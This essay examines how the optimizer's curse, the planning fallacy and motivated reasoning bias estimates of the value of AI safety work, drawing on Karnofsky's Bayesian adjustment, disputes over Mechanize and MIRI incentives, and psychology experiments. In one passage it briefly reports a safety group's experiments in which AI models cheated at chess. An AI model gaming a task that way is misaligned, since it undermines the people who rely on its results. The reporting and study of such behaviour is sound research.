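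Karnofsky compared a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. A beer-rating site he cites handles this by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66, so a beer with three five-star reviews scores only 3.97. He thought donors should likewise pull rough estimates toward what they would expect of an average charity.

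One of Karnofsky's examples is "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger threatens enormous harm unless you hand over a few dollars. Suppose the prior for an action's value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that the value is X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The corrected value is X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is corrected to about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so larger claims count for less. Karnofsky concluded that cutting an extravagant estimate by 99 percent may look cautious but still be far too small a correction.

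This result depends on the shape of the curves and on the error growing with the claim. On the log scale used above, with k fixed at 0.2, a claim of 100 times the typical value shrinks to 2.5 times, and a claim of 10,000 times to 6.3 times. The larger claim still counts for more, but by much less than the raw figures suggest.

The philosopher Toby Ord agreed in the comments that estimates should be adjusted toward a prior, but said the right prior for cases like Pascal's mugging is neither normal nor log-normal (normal on a log scale). If the best projects are far better than a normal distribution would predict, an extreme estimate is more likely to be true and needs a smaller discount. Karnofsky answered that he found the log-normal a more reasonable approximation than Ord did, and that most of his argument didn't depend on it.

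People who accept the log-normal curve can still disagree about its width. In the table, the error stays at 1 and only the true spread between projects changes.

| Standard deviation of true values (log10) | Range that covers about 95% of projects | k | An estimate of 100 times typical becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10-fold | 0.06 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 100-fold | 0.2 | 2.5 times |
| 1 | 10,000-fold | 0.5 | 10 times |
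| 2 | 100-million-fold | 0.8 | 40 times |

A commenter, David Barry, thought this width might be the main disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. He took a rough figure of $100 per life saved for one kind of health charity and assumed it represented the top 5 percent. If charities varied 10,000-fold, the typical one would save a life for about $4,500. If they varied tenfold, it would cost $260. He later noticed that he had forgotten to correct the $100 figure itself, so his dollar amounts aren't reliable, but the example shows how much the result depends on the assumed range.

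Nobody has a record of the true values of AI safety projects from which to choose a row. Someone who believes that the best safety projects are thousands of times better than ordinary ones can accept the method and still keep most of a very high estimate. That belief might be right, but it is also another input that a hopeful person can nudge upward.

Karnofsky did not think donors could usually put numbers on the prior and the error. He preferred to rely on his intuition, say so openly, and let others challenge it. He admitted that relying on intuition can be an excuse for believing what one wants, so his remedy for honest error leaves room for motivated reasoning.

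Luke Muehlhauser was more confident in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, where he called the Bayesian solution straightforward. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), an essay by a former GiveWell analyst who had led work on its main cost-effectiveness models, disagrees with both men. The analyst says that the correction works well for organisations with many past estimates and precise measurements of the outcomes, but that most donors have neither, and that ignorance isn't the same as having a prior. The analyst argues that if Karnofsky's intuition really were a prior, he could draw the curve and do the calculation.

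This is a good reason to distrust a corrected figure with two decimal places. But a funder who makes no correction is in effect setting k to 1, which is right only if the estimates contain no error or projects differ without limit. A rough discount is probably closer to the truth than none. The analyst advises looking at a project through several different models and favouring projects whose results people can observe.

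### The planning fallacy

An estimate can also be too optimistic before any selection takes place. In 1979, Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take or what it will cost, even when one knows that similar projects ran over. In their explanation, people picture the steps of their particular project and give too little thought to how others turned out.

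Imagining each step separately can mislead even a careful planner. If a research project has five stages and each has a 90 percent chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five do is only 59 percent. If research also loses 20 percent of its value with each year of delay, as the Center for AI Safety assumes, a project that finishes two years late is worth 36 percent less than planned.

In 1994 the psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted about 34 days on average and took about 56. Even their worst-case predictions averaged about 49 days.

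The students presumably wanted to finish early, so the result doesn't rule out motive as a cause of the error. Outsiders often predict later dates than the planner does, but this could be because they have less at stake or because they haven't pictured the plan in detail. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, thinks that many cost forecasts are deliberately low because a low figure helps promoters get approval. A safety researcher applying for a grant has a similar incentive. Imagining a plan going too smoothly may be enough to cause the planning fallacy, but in most real projects the planner also wants it to go that way.

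### A discount or a different estimator

These explanations call for different remedies. A funder who picks the highest of fifty honest estimates needs to discount it according to how uncertain the estimates are and how much the projects really differ. Replacing her with another honest funder would not help, because the estimate the new funder picked would also be high partly because of error. For the planning fallacy, the discount can be based on how far similar projects overran, as in reference class forecasting. If only believers join a field, an analyst can also consult people who considered the work and turned it down.

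If motive inflates an estimate, the remedy is to change who makes it or when. The director of the training course could have someone else estimate its value, or could write down her method before she signs the lease. A formula can't correct this bias, because she would choose the prior as well as the estimate.

The statistical discount partly protects against shading. With k at 0.2, the 4.3-fold exaggeration from the previous section's example raises the corrected figure by only about a third. But k is that low only when the funder treats the estimate as very unreliable. If the director persuades the funder that her figures are reliable, k rises and more of the exaggeration remains in the corrected figure.

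## The view that the bias runs in both directions

Wishful thinking could also make an estimate of the director's training course too low. Suppose an engineer at a company that builds AI makes his own estimate, and would prefer to hear that the danger is small. If he sets each of the eight inputs in the earlier table too low by a factor of 1.2, the course saves 52 lives instead of 225, and the cost per life rises from about $4,400 to about $19,000. A funder with a limit of $5,000 per life would then turn the course down, although it would pass under the neutral guesses. The engineer's answer differs from the director's by a factor of 18, even though none of their inputs differ by more than 44 percent.

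### Who might want a low estimate

People who build AI have the most obvious motive to deny its danger, since their income and reputation depend on the technology, but they can also keep working without denying it. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe how a researcher at OpenAI may believe that AI will destroy the world whether or not he works there, so he may as well take the salary and a chance of being on the winning team. Yudkowsky and Soares think people overuse this explanation, but it shows that wishful thinking can affect estimates of counterfactual impact as well as risk, since the researcher wants to believe that his own work changes nothing, whereas the director wants to believe that hers changes a lot.

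Some builders do seem to accept the danger. The journalist Jasmine Sun, whom Qureshi interviewed for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has spent time among AI researchers in Silicon Valley. Some of those researchers think their technology might kill everyone and are building it anyway. Sun's interviews with them were off the record, so outsiders can't easily check how common this view is.

Executives' motives are harder to infer. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a forum post, found that most major technology executives played down or dismissed the risk of extinction. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in the AI newsletter The Batch, argues that some AI scientists and developers have direct incentives to create fear. A popular version of this argument is that warnings of extinction advertise the power of a company's product. The usual reply is that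 a government that believed the warnings might shut the industry down. Commercial interest explains little if it can account for both alarm and reassurance. A forum commenter objected to such explanations in general because they are too easy to vary and need further evidence.

People with no financial interest in AI can also have reasons to dismiss its dangers. *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* is about existential risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In it, an invented character, Eli, hears a frightened speaker on a podcast and dismisses him as an anxious Luddite, although the speaker seems smart. Eli thinks alarmists give AI safety a bad name and make it harder to discuss misinformation and the concentration of power. Someone who works on those problems might therefore undervalue work on preventing extinction.

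Safety workers may themselves wish the danger were small. A LessWrong commenter who had researched cognitive biases for years pointed out that most people who fear an AI catastrophe are also enthusiastic about technology. They hope AI will end disease and involuntary death, perhaps in time to save people they love. The commenter was hugely tempted to overrate reassuring arguments. They acknowledged that safety workers also have motives to believe in doom, such as group loyalty and wanting to be proved right, but thought that on average motivated reasoning favours one side more, apparently reassurance. Nobody has measured this balance, and the commenter's conclusion is flattering to people who think the danger is large, because it means they believe so against their own wishes.

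Hope for AI's benefits can also push two inputs in opposite directions, making a catastrophe seem less likely but safety research more likely to succeed, since success is how people would get the benefits safely. Fear can do the reverse. Yudkowsky says he announced in the early 2020s that technical work on alignment would not be finished in time. Someone who exaggerates the danger therefore doesn't necessarily exaggerate the value of safety work. Suppose an optimist puts the risk at 5 percent and thinks a project removes a thousandth of it, while a pessimist puts it at 95 percent and thinks the project removes a hundred-thousandth. The optimist's estimate of the project's value is about five times the pessimist's.

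### A former believer's account

A mathematician and computer scientist who had once considered AI safety a good career described the opposite experience on the Effective Altruism Forum. The writer had come to think that most of their belief in AI risk came from three mistakes, one of which was motivated reasoning. Their skills already offered wealth, fun and respect, so all they still wanted was cosmic significance, which a career spent preventing extinction promised.

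Another mistake was about language. The term "self-driving car" suggests a machine with intentions, so the writer tried calling it a "pre-driven car", which follows rules its manufacturer wrote and fails when something unforeseen happens. The writer found no argument for AI risk that stayed convincing after this kind of translation. The exercise may well remove some false impressions, but a machine can be dangerous without having intentions, since a pre-driven car can still run someone over.

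The third mistake was anchoring, or staying too close to the first number that comes to mind. People write the number of lives the universe could hold as a power of ten, but they usually write probabilities as percentages, where 30 zeros after the decimal point look absurd. The writer thought this leads people to set tiny probabilities far too high, and that there was a good argument for putting the chance that safety work is effective below 10^-50.

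That is about the chance of correctly calling 166 coin tosses in a row, and it is hard to see what evidence about a research field could justify so much confidence. The writer described their defence of the number as a very rough draft. Even with this probability, the expected value could still be as high as 100 lives if the funder accepts Bostrom's figure of 10^52 future lives. If only the 8 billion people now alive are at stake, the expected value is practically zero.

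The account is good evidence that self-flattery can draw people into the field, because the writer had little to gain from admitting it. But it is one person's memory, like the medical consultant's, and someone who has left a field may want to think their earlier belief was foolish. It also explains only why the writer believed in the risk, so readers asked for arguments about the risk itself. One commenter rejected the argument from vast numbers of future lives but still considered many safety projects top priorities, because most moral systems count extinction as bad even without that argument.

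### The accusations about Mechanize and MIRI

Disputes about motive easily become personal. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that the online debate has begun to turn tribal, with people calling each other "doomer" or "accelerationist".

One such dispute began with *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay by the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims eventually to automate all valuable work in the economy. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on parables instead of evidence, and that its theory makes no testable predictions about existing AI systems. They also argue that companies can make AI safe in the ordinary way, by releasing it, noticing problems and fixing them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. If they are right, catastrophe is less likely and separate safety research probably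 adds less to what companies would do anyway, both of which lower the estimated value of safety work.

A reader reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026. Nick Laing commented that the arguments of Barnett and colleagues were reasonable, but that he found it hard to read them in good faith when their business was to speed up AI. Yarrow Bouchard replied that the same logic applies to Yudkowsky and Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about extinction from AI. Bouchard thought they would probably lose their jobs if they announced that the risk was very low.

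MIRI paid Yudkowsky $599,970 and Soares $236,614 in 2024, not counting benefits, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025). Earlier filings collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* list Yudkowsky's pay as $188,233 in 2022 and $573,477 in 2023. His pay tripled in a year, but Bouchard dates Yudkowsky's core views to about 2005, so the raise can't explain why he adopted them, though it could make them harder to give up.

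The filings also show that MIRI didn't depend on 2024's donors to pay him. It received $595,907 in contributions that year, slightly less than his pay, and spent $6.5 million. It relied largely on reserves, including what remained from 2021, when it received $25.8 million in contributions. At the 2024 rate of loss, its net assets of $15.2 million would last about three years, after which it would need donors again.

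Thomas Kwa, who had worked at MIRI, replied that such pay was not high for the AI industry and that Barnett stood to gain far more if Mechanize succeeded. Kwa thought that if Yudkowsky decided extinction was unlikely and moved to another problem in alignment, donors who shared his outlook would probably keep funding him. Someone else pointed out that Soares had been a software engineer at Microsoft and Google and could go back to industry.

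Yudkowsky said that a donor once gave him cryptocurrency, separately from MIRI, partly so that he could afford to change his mind. He also said that he had already changed MIRI's public mission twice. In 2001 he told its main funder, who was paying for rapid progress in AI, that alignment might need work. In the early 2020s he moved the organisation from technical research to warning the public. The first change shows some willingness to risk a funder's support. But both changes reflected greater worry about AI, so neither shows what he would do if he came to think the danger was small.

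Barnett accepted that the charge of motivated reasoning was more plausible against him than against Yudkowsky, but said it didn't match his experience. He had been arguing against AI risk in hundreds of comments and posts since at least 2023, before he planned to start a company, and he could have kept quiet. Another commenter replied that this was evidence against deliberate deception, but that motivated reasoning is largely self-deception. Barnett thought people's social groups influence their views far more than money does.

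Both men's supporters can therefore say that the views came before the money. Selection would produce the same pattern, because people who think AI is safe are more likely to found companies that accelerate it, and people who think it will kill everyone are more likely to work for MIRI, even if neither group's pay changes anyone's mind. Bouchard mentioned MIRI's salaries to show how easy such accusations are to make, and didn't claim that money had influenced either side.

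A commenter called David T thought the larger difference was between what people can earn from strong views about AI, on either side, and what they can earn from strong views about malaria or factory farming. That difference matters more to a funder comparing safety research with malaria nets. Mechanize and MIRI disagree about almost everything, but both benefit when people think AI is extremely important, so their agreement on that point shouldn't reassure the funder much.

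### How much to believe someone with a motive

Suppose a funder thinks there is an even chance that a training programme is worthwhile, and asks one of its employees. He would call it worthwhile with probability 0.95 if it is, and with probability 0.80 if it isn't, because he wants to keep his job. If he calls it worthwhile, the probability that it is becomes:

0.5 × 0.95 ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.54

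His testimony raises the funder's confidence that the programme is good only from 50 to 54 percent. Praise from an observer with no stake, who would praise a bad programme with probability 0.20, would raise it to 83 percent. If the employee would praise the programme whether it was good or bad, her confidence should stay at 50 percent. His motive is no reason to go lower, because his praise would count against the programme only if he were more likely to praise bad programmes than good ones. Critics are therefore wrong to treat a person's salary as evidence that their conclusion is false.

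Asking more employees helps less than it seems. If ten of them gave the same answer and their errors were independent, the funder's belief would rise to 85 percent. But they share an employer and probably much of their information, so the tenth answer may add almost nothing to the first.

An unfavourable answer is much more informative than a favourable one. The employee would criticise a good programme with probability 0.05 and a bad one with probability 0.20, so his criticism lowers the funder's belief that the programme is good from 50 to 20 percent.

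For the same reason, negative results from researchers with a motive deserve attention. A forum commenter suggested that one could roughly guess an AI safety group's results from its members' opinions. A member of the group replied that people could also have guessed the results of researchers who believed that cigarettes cause cancer. Good researchers with such a belief still report negative results and avoid overstating their claims, because bad methods would hurt their cause. The group had said openly that it did not think current models posed a danger of escaping human control. It had also published the transcripts and code for its experiments, including some in which AI models cheated at chess, and the member who replied had not been able to predict which models would cheat.

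This is a good defence of the experiments. Outsiders can check a transcript, although they can't learn from it which other experiments the group could have run. Cost-benefit estimates are harder to defend this way, because even if the director published her spreadsheet, a critic couldn't check her guess about how much of the risk her graduates' research removes.

Laing thought that because so much about AI is speculative, people with enormous sums at stake should get less airtime, and he compared companies that accelerate AI to tobacco companies. Another commenter, fergusq, asked him which of the essay's conclusions he thought were motivated. Asking about specific conclusions is the better approach when readers can check the claims for themselves. Barnett's claim that the book offers little evidence, for example, isn't wrong just because of his business. A weak argument from someone with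 a strong motive can even count against their conclusion, since they have probably looked hard for a better one.

### Projects that nobody examines

Critics of motivated reasoning mostly examine projects that went ahead, and Zhang later admitted that his own critique did the same. A funded project leaves a budget and results that people can criticise, but there is usually nothing to examine when a funder rejects a good proposal or a student talks herself out of a useful career.

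Reviewing only funded projects can make honest errors look like a bias toward action. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, half of them good, and misjudges a fifth of each half. She funds 40 good projects and 10 bad ones, and rejects 40 bad projects and 10 good ones. A critic who reviews only the funded projects finds 10 mistakes, all overestimates, and misses the 10 underestimates among the rejected proposals.

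If she responds by becoming stricter, she may do less good. Suppose each project costs $1 million, a good one saves 400 lives, a bad one saves 100, and the same money would save 200 lives elsewhere. Her original choices save 7,000 more lives than spending the money elsewhere would. Under a stricter standard, she funds 25 good projects and 5 bad ones. She has half as many failures to explain, but the gain falls to 4,500 lives.

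The statistical correction in the previous section avoids some of this problem because it also raises low estimates. With k at 0.2, an estimate of one-hundredth of the typical value rises to about 0.4 times the typical value. A funder who instead divides every estimate by three because the funded projects disappointed her lowers even the estimates that were already low.

Some rejected projects would have done harm, another funder may support a good one, and the money remains available for something else. But a researcher who doesn't get a grant may take a different job, and some chances to influence a law or a company's policy don't come again. A funder could check whether she is too strict by following up a random sample of the proposals she rejected, including any that went ahead with someone else's money.

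## Whether wanting a conclusion changes what people estimate

Psychologists can test whether a motive changes people's conclusions by giving some people a reason to want one answer and others a reason to want the opposite, then comparing what the two groups conclude. If the experimenters assign these reasons at random, the groups start with the same beliefs on average, so a reliable difference between them is good evidence that the motive mattered. Many well-known experiments don't meet this standard. None of those below tested people who work on AI safety, and nobody can give the founders of Mechanize a new motive to see whether their view of AI changes.

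### Building a case for the wanted answer

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed decades of research and concluded that people who want a particular answer search their memories for facts and rules that support it, and accept it only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They feel objective because they don't realise that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind.

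An experiment by Klein and Kunda shows that wanting a conclusion can bias people's estimates, but only within limits. Students who expected to play a history trivia game saw a man answer every sample question correctly. Those who expected him to be their partner rated him as better at history than those who expected him to be their opponent. The second group couldn't ignore a perfect score, so they still rated him above average, but they discounted it by judging that the average student was better at trivia and that luck mattered more than the first group thought. The director of a course can similarly make it look better by lowering her estimate of what its graduates would have achieved without it.

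The effect of wanting a conclusion can be small. Dunning and colleagues told some students that social skills lead to success in business, and told others that task skills do. The students then rated themselves higher on the skills they had been told lead to success, but the largest average change was 4.3 points on a 100-point scale.

People also need material to support the conclusion they want. In several studies, participants read or watched material about a stranger, and liked that person more if they expected to depend on them, for example as a date or a task partner. When Omoto and Borgida gave participants only trivial facts, such as the other person's favourite foods and colours, expecting a date no longer raised the ratings. If Kunda is right that these participants had too little information to justify a higher rating, motivated reasoning should be easy in a cost-effectiveness spreadsheet,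 because its author can find an argument for changing almost any row.

### Testing an unwelcome claim

Suppose the director of a course claims that everyone who took it still works in safety research. A reviewer has files on four people, each showing one fact: the first took the course, the second didn't, the third works in safety research and the fourth doesn't. To test the claim, he has to find out whether the first person is still in the field and, though most people forget to check this, whether the fourth took the course. Nothing he could learn about the other two would disprove the claim.

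Only about a fifth of people usually solve the Wason selection task, a puzzle about testing a rule. In *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) tested whether people do better when they want the rule to be false. They used a questionnaire to classify 44 students as high or low in "emotional lability", meaning how strong and changeable their emotions were. Each student then tested a randomly chosen rule about a group of monks and rabbis, either that everyone with high lability had died early or that everyone with low lability had.

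Of the 24 students whose own type would die early if the rule were true, 11 (46 percent) solved the puzzle, compared with 2 of the other 20 (10 percent). The gap is 36 percentage points, but with so few students the true gap could plausibly be from about 12 to 60.

A second experiment, with 80 students, used stereotypes such as "All women are bad drivers". When the rule insulted a student's own group, 52 percent solved the puzzle, compared with 16 percent of everyone else. Only 14 percent succeeded when the rule flattered their own group, so familiarity with the stereotype doesn't explain the difference.

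The students with a motive reasoned better than the rest. But people check unwelcome claims more carefully than welcome ones, and this can bias an estimate. Suppose an analyst hopes for a high figure, and her draft contains ten honest mistakes. Five each raise the result by a factor of 1.2, and five each lower it by the same factor. If she catches 46 percent of the mistakes that lower the result and 10 percent of those that raise it, the final estimate will be about 40 percent too high. The catch rates come from the first experiment and are only an illustration. Every correction she makes is right, so an honest record of her corrections would not look suspicious.

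### Guesses and probabilities

Wishful thinking has been harder to find when researchers ask for a probability. In an early experiment that Kunda describes, Marks instead asked children to predict, yes or no, whether they would draw a picture card from a mixed pack. The children knew the proportion of pictures in the pack, but more of them said yes when a picture would win them a point than when it would lose them one.

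In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995) showed people a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and asked for the numerical probability of drawing one of the colours at random. In four experiments, their estimates were no higher when drawing that colour would bring them a gain than when it would bring them a loss.

Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, reviewed this research and combined the results of experiments that varied how desirable an outcome was. They left out cases in which people could influence the outcome, because someone who wants to pass an exam may study harder and be right to feel optimistic. They described nine ways a wish might affect a forecast, and discussed whether wanting something might make people more pessimistic about it. Their *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (2009) reported that desire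 affects likelihood judgements differently from outright predictions.

One explanation is "biased guessing", in which someone who has to name an outcome with little to go on can name the one they want without thinking it more probable. For example, a child who wants a picture card and knows that half the cards are pictures can still say "picture" because she has to guess. Five experiments in *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) supported this explanation.

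If this is right, a funder should learn more by asking the director for the probability that a graduate will stay in research than by asking whether the graduate will stay. But the jar experiments don't show that her probability would be unbiased, because people can estimate the proportion of red beads by looking, and she can't see how much of the risk a year of research removes. The absence of bias also fits Kunda's theory, since people looking at a jar have little with which to argue for the answer they want, so the two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to.

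Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008), in *Predicting World Cup Results*, looked for wishful thinking in football predictions. They promised participants money if a particular team won its next match, and picked the team at random so that people's hopes would be unrelated to their knowledge of football. They remained unconvinced that wishful thinking affected the predictions, and called a companion paper *Wishful thinking in predicting world cup results: Still elusive*.

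### Paying people to be accurate

Wishful thinking can persist even when people have financial incentives for accuracy and plenty of feedback. Massey and colleagues (2011) gave sports fans both while they predicted results throughout a season, and the fans were as over-optimistic about their preferred teams after four months as after four weeks. The researchers had suggested that experience might not help because fans who learn more about the teams can tell them apart better but also have more facts with which to justify a hopeful prediction.

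Incentives work better in some other studies. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review by Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), cites experiments in which rewards for accuracy, reminders to be accurate and feedback about bias each reduced motivated reasoning to some degree. On the card puzzle, however, a larger prize won't make someone think of checking the fourth file, and Dawson and colleagues report that people offered money have generally tried hard and still failed.

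The timing of an incentive may matter too. In experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, people who expected to justify their judgements to others made some errors less often, but only if they knew they would have to do so before they saw the evidence. These people had no reason to want a particular answer. Kunda suspected that for people who do want a particular answer, an incentive to be accurate could even increase the bias, because they would put more effort into defending it. Nobody had seriously tested this when she wrote.

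A funder could pay the director for accurately predicting how many graduates will still be in research after five years, but not for accurately estimating how much their research lowers the probability of catastrophe, because nobody will find out whether that estimate was right.

### Different beliefs can look like different motives

Suppose Ann and Ben read a study that concludes the director's course doesn't work. Before reading it, Ann thought there was a 90 percent chance that the course works, and Ben thought there was a 10 percent chance. Both think that 70 percent of such studies are sound. A sound study gets the right answer 90 percent of the time, and a flawed one gets it half the time.

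If Ann is right about the course, a sound study was unlikely to produce this result. Given her beliefs, the chance was 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 percent. She should therefore put the probability that this study is sound at:

0.7 × 0.18 ÷ (0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.46

The same calculation gives 0.79 for Ben. Ann trusts the study much less than he does, although neither of them cares whether the course works. An experimenter who saw only their ratings might well accuse her of defending the course.

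People usually want their existing beliefs to be true, so explanations based on desire and on prior belief predict the same ratings of evidence. Hutmacher and colleagues call this the observational equivalence problem, and it affects many classic studies. In one that Kunda discusses, students who were told they had a (fictitious) enzyme deficiency rated the test for it as less accurate than other students did. Fear may have made them doubt the test, but most students also have good reason to think they are healthy, which makes a bad result more likely to be a mistake.

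Random assignment doesn't always separate wanting a conclusion from having reason to believe it. Dawson and colleagues randomly chose which students got a rule implying their own early death, but a healthy student could reasonably have doubted that rule more than one about other people. People tend to do better on the card puzzle when they suspect that the rule is false. Klein and Kunda's trivia experiment better separates the two, because learning that a man will be your partner is no evidence of how much history he knows.

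Kunda tried another way to separate the effect of motive from that of existing beliefs. She gave men and women an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the danger as serious. Men showed no such pattern. If the women had doubted the article only because heavy consumers think better of caffeine, men who consumed a lot should have doubted it too. This is fairly persuasive, although women who had drunk coffee for years without getting ill had some evidence of their own against the article's claim.

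A 1979 study by Lord, Ross and Lepper is harder to explain by prior belief alone. They gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Each side criticised the methods of the unwelcome study more, and the two sides ended up further apart. Under the assumptions in the example above, one favourable and one unfavourable study would cancel out and leave Ann and Ben where they started. A single study did move both sides toward its conclusion at first, but participants rejected unwelcome evidence once they had received a list of criticisms.

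According to Hutmacher and colleagues, Celniker and Ditto (2024) measured beliefs and wishes separately. They asked participants whether a policy works (a belief) and whether they support it (a proxy for a wish). Participants then rated the methods of an invented study of the policy, but only some of them knew its results. The others provided a baseline, because they couldn't mark the study down for its conclusion. Beliefs and wishes both contributed to biased ratings. The study can't show which came first, since people may support a policy because they think it works, or persuade themselves that it works because they support it.

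Hutmacher and colleagues conclude that motivated reasoning is real and that researchers have found the basic effect again and again, but that in a given case it is often unclear how much of a biased judgement comes from motive. They also want more systematic repetition of the core experiments. Their review gives different verdicts on different stages of reasoning. People remember welcome information slightly better than unwelcome information, but the effect is small and varies a lot between studies. The evidence is clearest for how people judge information once it is in front of them. (Herd's model of compounding bias used effect sizes from several of these stages.)

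### Judging AI from a table of results

Many experiments ask how convincing a study is, which has no correct answer. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, used questions that do. They first asked German adults about their attitudes to AI, and then showed them results from an invented evaluation. One version compared how satisfied people were with two ways of processing parking permits:

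| Who processed the application | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 348 | 98 | 78% |
| AI | 202 | 41 | 83% |

Participants didn't see the last column, so they had to work out that the AI did better even though the clerks had more satisfied customers. Other participants saw the same figures with the labels swapped, so that the clerks did better, or with the neutral labels "Municipality A" and "Municipality B".

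The parking study had 1,692 participants. Compared with people who saw neutral labels, those whose attitudes to AI strongly agreed with the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it, and those whose attitudes strongly conflicted with it were more than 20 points less likely. A second study, with 2,464 participants, found a similar pattern for the safety of self-driving cars. For software that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, unwelcome results made people less accurate, but welcome results did not make them significantly more accurate.

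The bias affected both people who liked AI and people who disliked it, as one would expect if wishes can push estimates of AI safety work up or down. Opinions about how strictly the government should regulate AI had a clear effect only in the prisoner case, where unwelcome results lowered accuracy by up to 15 points.

Participants in the parking study chose the correct one of two options only 52 percent of the time. Many must have been guessing or comparing the wrong numbers, and people who can't work out an answer may fall back on their general opinion of AI. That resembles biased guessing more than a determined effort to reject bad news. An analyst who can calculate a percentage would presumably make fewer mistakes with this table, but nobody can settle how much a year of safety research is worth that way.

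The attitude questions also mixed beliefs, such as whether AI makes errors, with feelings, such as whether it is exciting or sinister, so it is unclear from the results which of these influenced the answers. Hemesath and Tepe mention another possibility, from a model by Little in which people sometimes completely reject information that would lead them to a less pleasant belief. A participant who distrusted the whole evaluation might have answered from prior opinion even after reading the table correctly. Hemesath and Tepe suggest testing this by varying the source, for example attributing the same figures to an independent scientific body or to a partisan think tank.

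Decision-makers may not do better than the public. Christensen and Moynihan, whose method Hemesath and Tepe adapted, reported that politicians were more resistant than ordinary citizens to attempts to reduce their bias.

### People who approve of their own bias

Kunda's account assumes that people want to be objective and mistakenly think they are. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, argue that this assumption is wrong when a belief seems morally good. They began with two online surveys, of 122 and 225 adults in the United States, about questions such as whether God exists, whether people have free will and whether genetically modified food is safe. Respondents sometimes held a belief, and felt justified in holding it, while admitting they lacked evidence for it. Their view of a belief's moral value helped predict how they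 judged it, even after accounting for how much evidence they thought they had.

In three further experiments, Cusimano and Lombrozo gave people moral reasons to prefer a conclusion, for example because the alternative would be disrespectful or risky. Participants recognised that these reasons had affected their judgement but still thought they had reasoned as they should. People usually see more bias in others than in themselves, but these participants did not.

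Safety workers could easily have moral reasons of this kind. A researcher may feel that doubting the value of the work is disloyal to colleagues, or that underestimating a threat to everyone alive is worse than overestimating it. The second thought is a sensible reason to act before the evidence is complete, but not to raise the probability in a cost-benefit estimate, because the calculation already multiplies that probability by the number of lives at stake. For example, a project with a 1 percent chance of saving 10,000 people saves 100 in expectation. An analyst who writes 2 percent because so many lives are at stake counts those lives twice and gets 200.

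Telling someone that her wishes have biased her estimate may not help, since she may already know this and think the bias is justified. A reviewer would do better to ask what probability she would give if nothing depended on the answer.

### What the experiments can't tell a funder

Psychological research gives reason to expect some motivated reasoning among people who estimate the value of safety work. Experts can be biased too, since Hutmacher and colleagues cite evidence that even clinical psychologists favour information that supports their diagnosis. The research they review is divided on whether careful thinkers are less biased or just better at finding justifications. The bias may also be worse than usual in these estimates, because people seem most prone to it when the evidence is ambiguous, as it is for the most important inputs.

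A funder can't use these results to work out how much to discount an estimate. A 20-point change in how often people read a table correctly doesn't show by what percentage the director skews each input. The participants were also mostly students or members of the public with little at stake. A safety researcher whose salary depends on the answer has a stronger motive, but she also has more time to check her work and colleagues who may challenge it.

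A direct test could copy the trivia experiment. Researchers would give the same project file to a group of analysts and promise half of them, chosen at random, a bonus if a funder approved the project. Suppose that the bonus led analysts to set each of the eight inputs in the earlier example 20 percent too high, and that honest estimates typically differ from one another by a factor of ten. A study with about 80 analysts would then have an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias. If the bonus led them to raise each input by only 5 percent, their estimates would still be almost 50 percent too high, but the study would need about 1,100 analysts for the same chance of detecting the bias.

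## What happened when estimates were re-examined

Zhang's critique of effective altruism proposes testing for motivated reasoning by rechecking an organisation's estimates. If motive often distorts them, most of the mistakes found should favour the organisation, and a more careful analysis should usually give a lower figure. A reader added that if motive rarely matters, mistakes should go in both directions about equally often, and Zhang agreed that this was roughly right.

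### Why a lower figure doesn't prove motive

Zhang also told the reader about a complication he had cut from the critique. The highest of several honest estimates tends to be too high (the optimizer's curse), so a checker would find overestimates for the projects an organisation chose even if nobody there reasoned wishfully.

Suppose an organisation honestly estimates how many lives each of twenty projects would save. Each would actually save 100, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 40 lives. The organisation runs the two projects with the highest estimates, which average about 165 lives. A reviewer who checks only those two will find that their estimates were about two-thirds too high.

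The reviewer would learn more from the eighteen projects that the organisation turned down. Honest estimates for these would average about 93 lives, which is slightly too low, because the largest overestimates are in the two winners. If hopeful staff had added 30 lives to every estimate, the eighteen would average about 123. Errors that lean upward in projects nobody chose for their high scores are therefore better evidence of motive. (The list would have to include ideas that no enthusiast had proposed, since enthusiasts' proposals tend to be overestimated from the start.)

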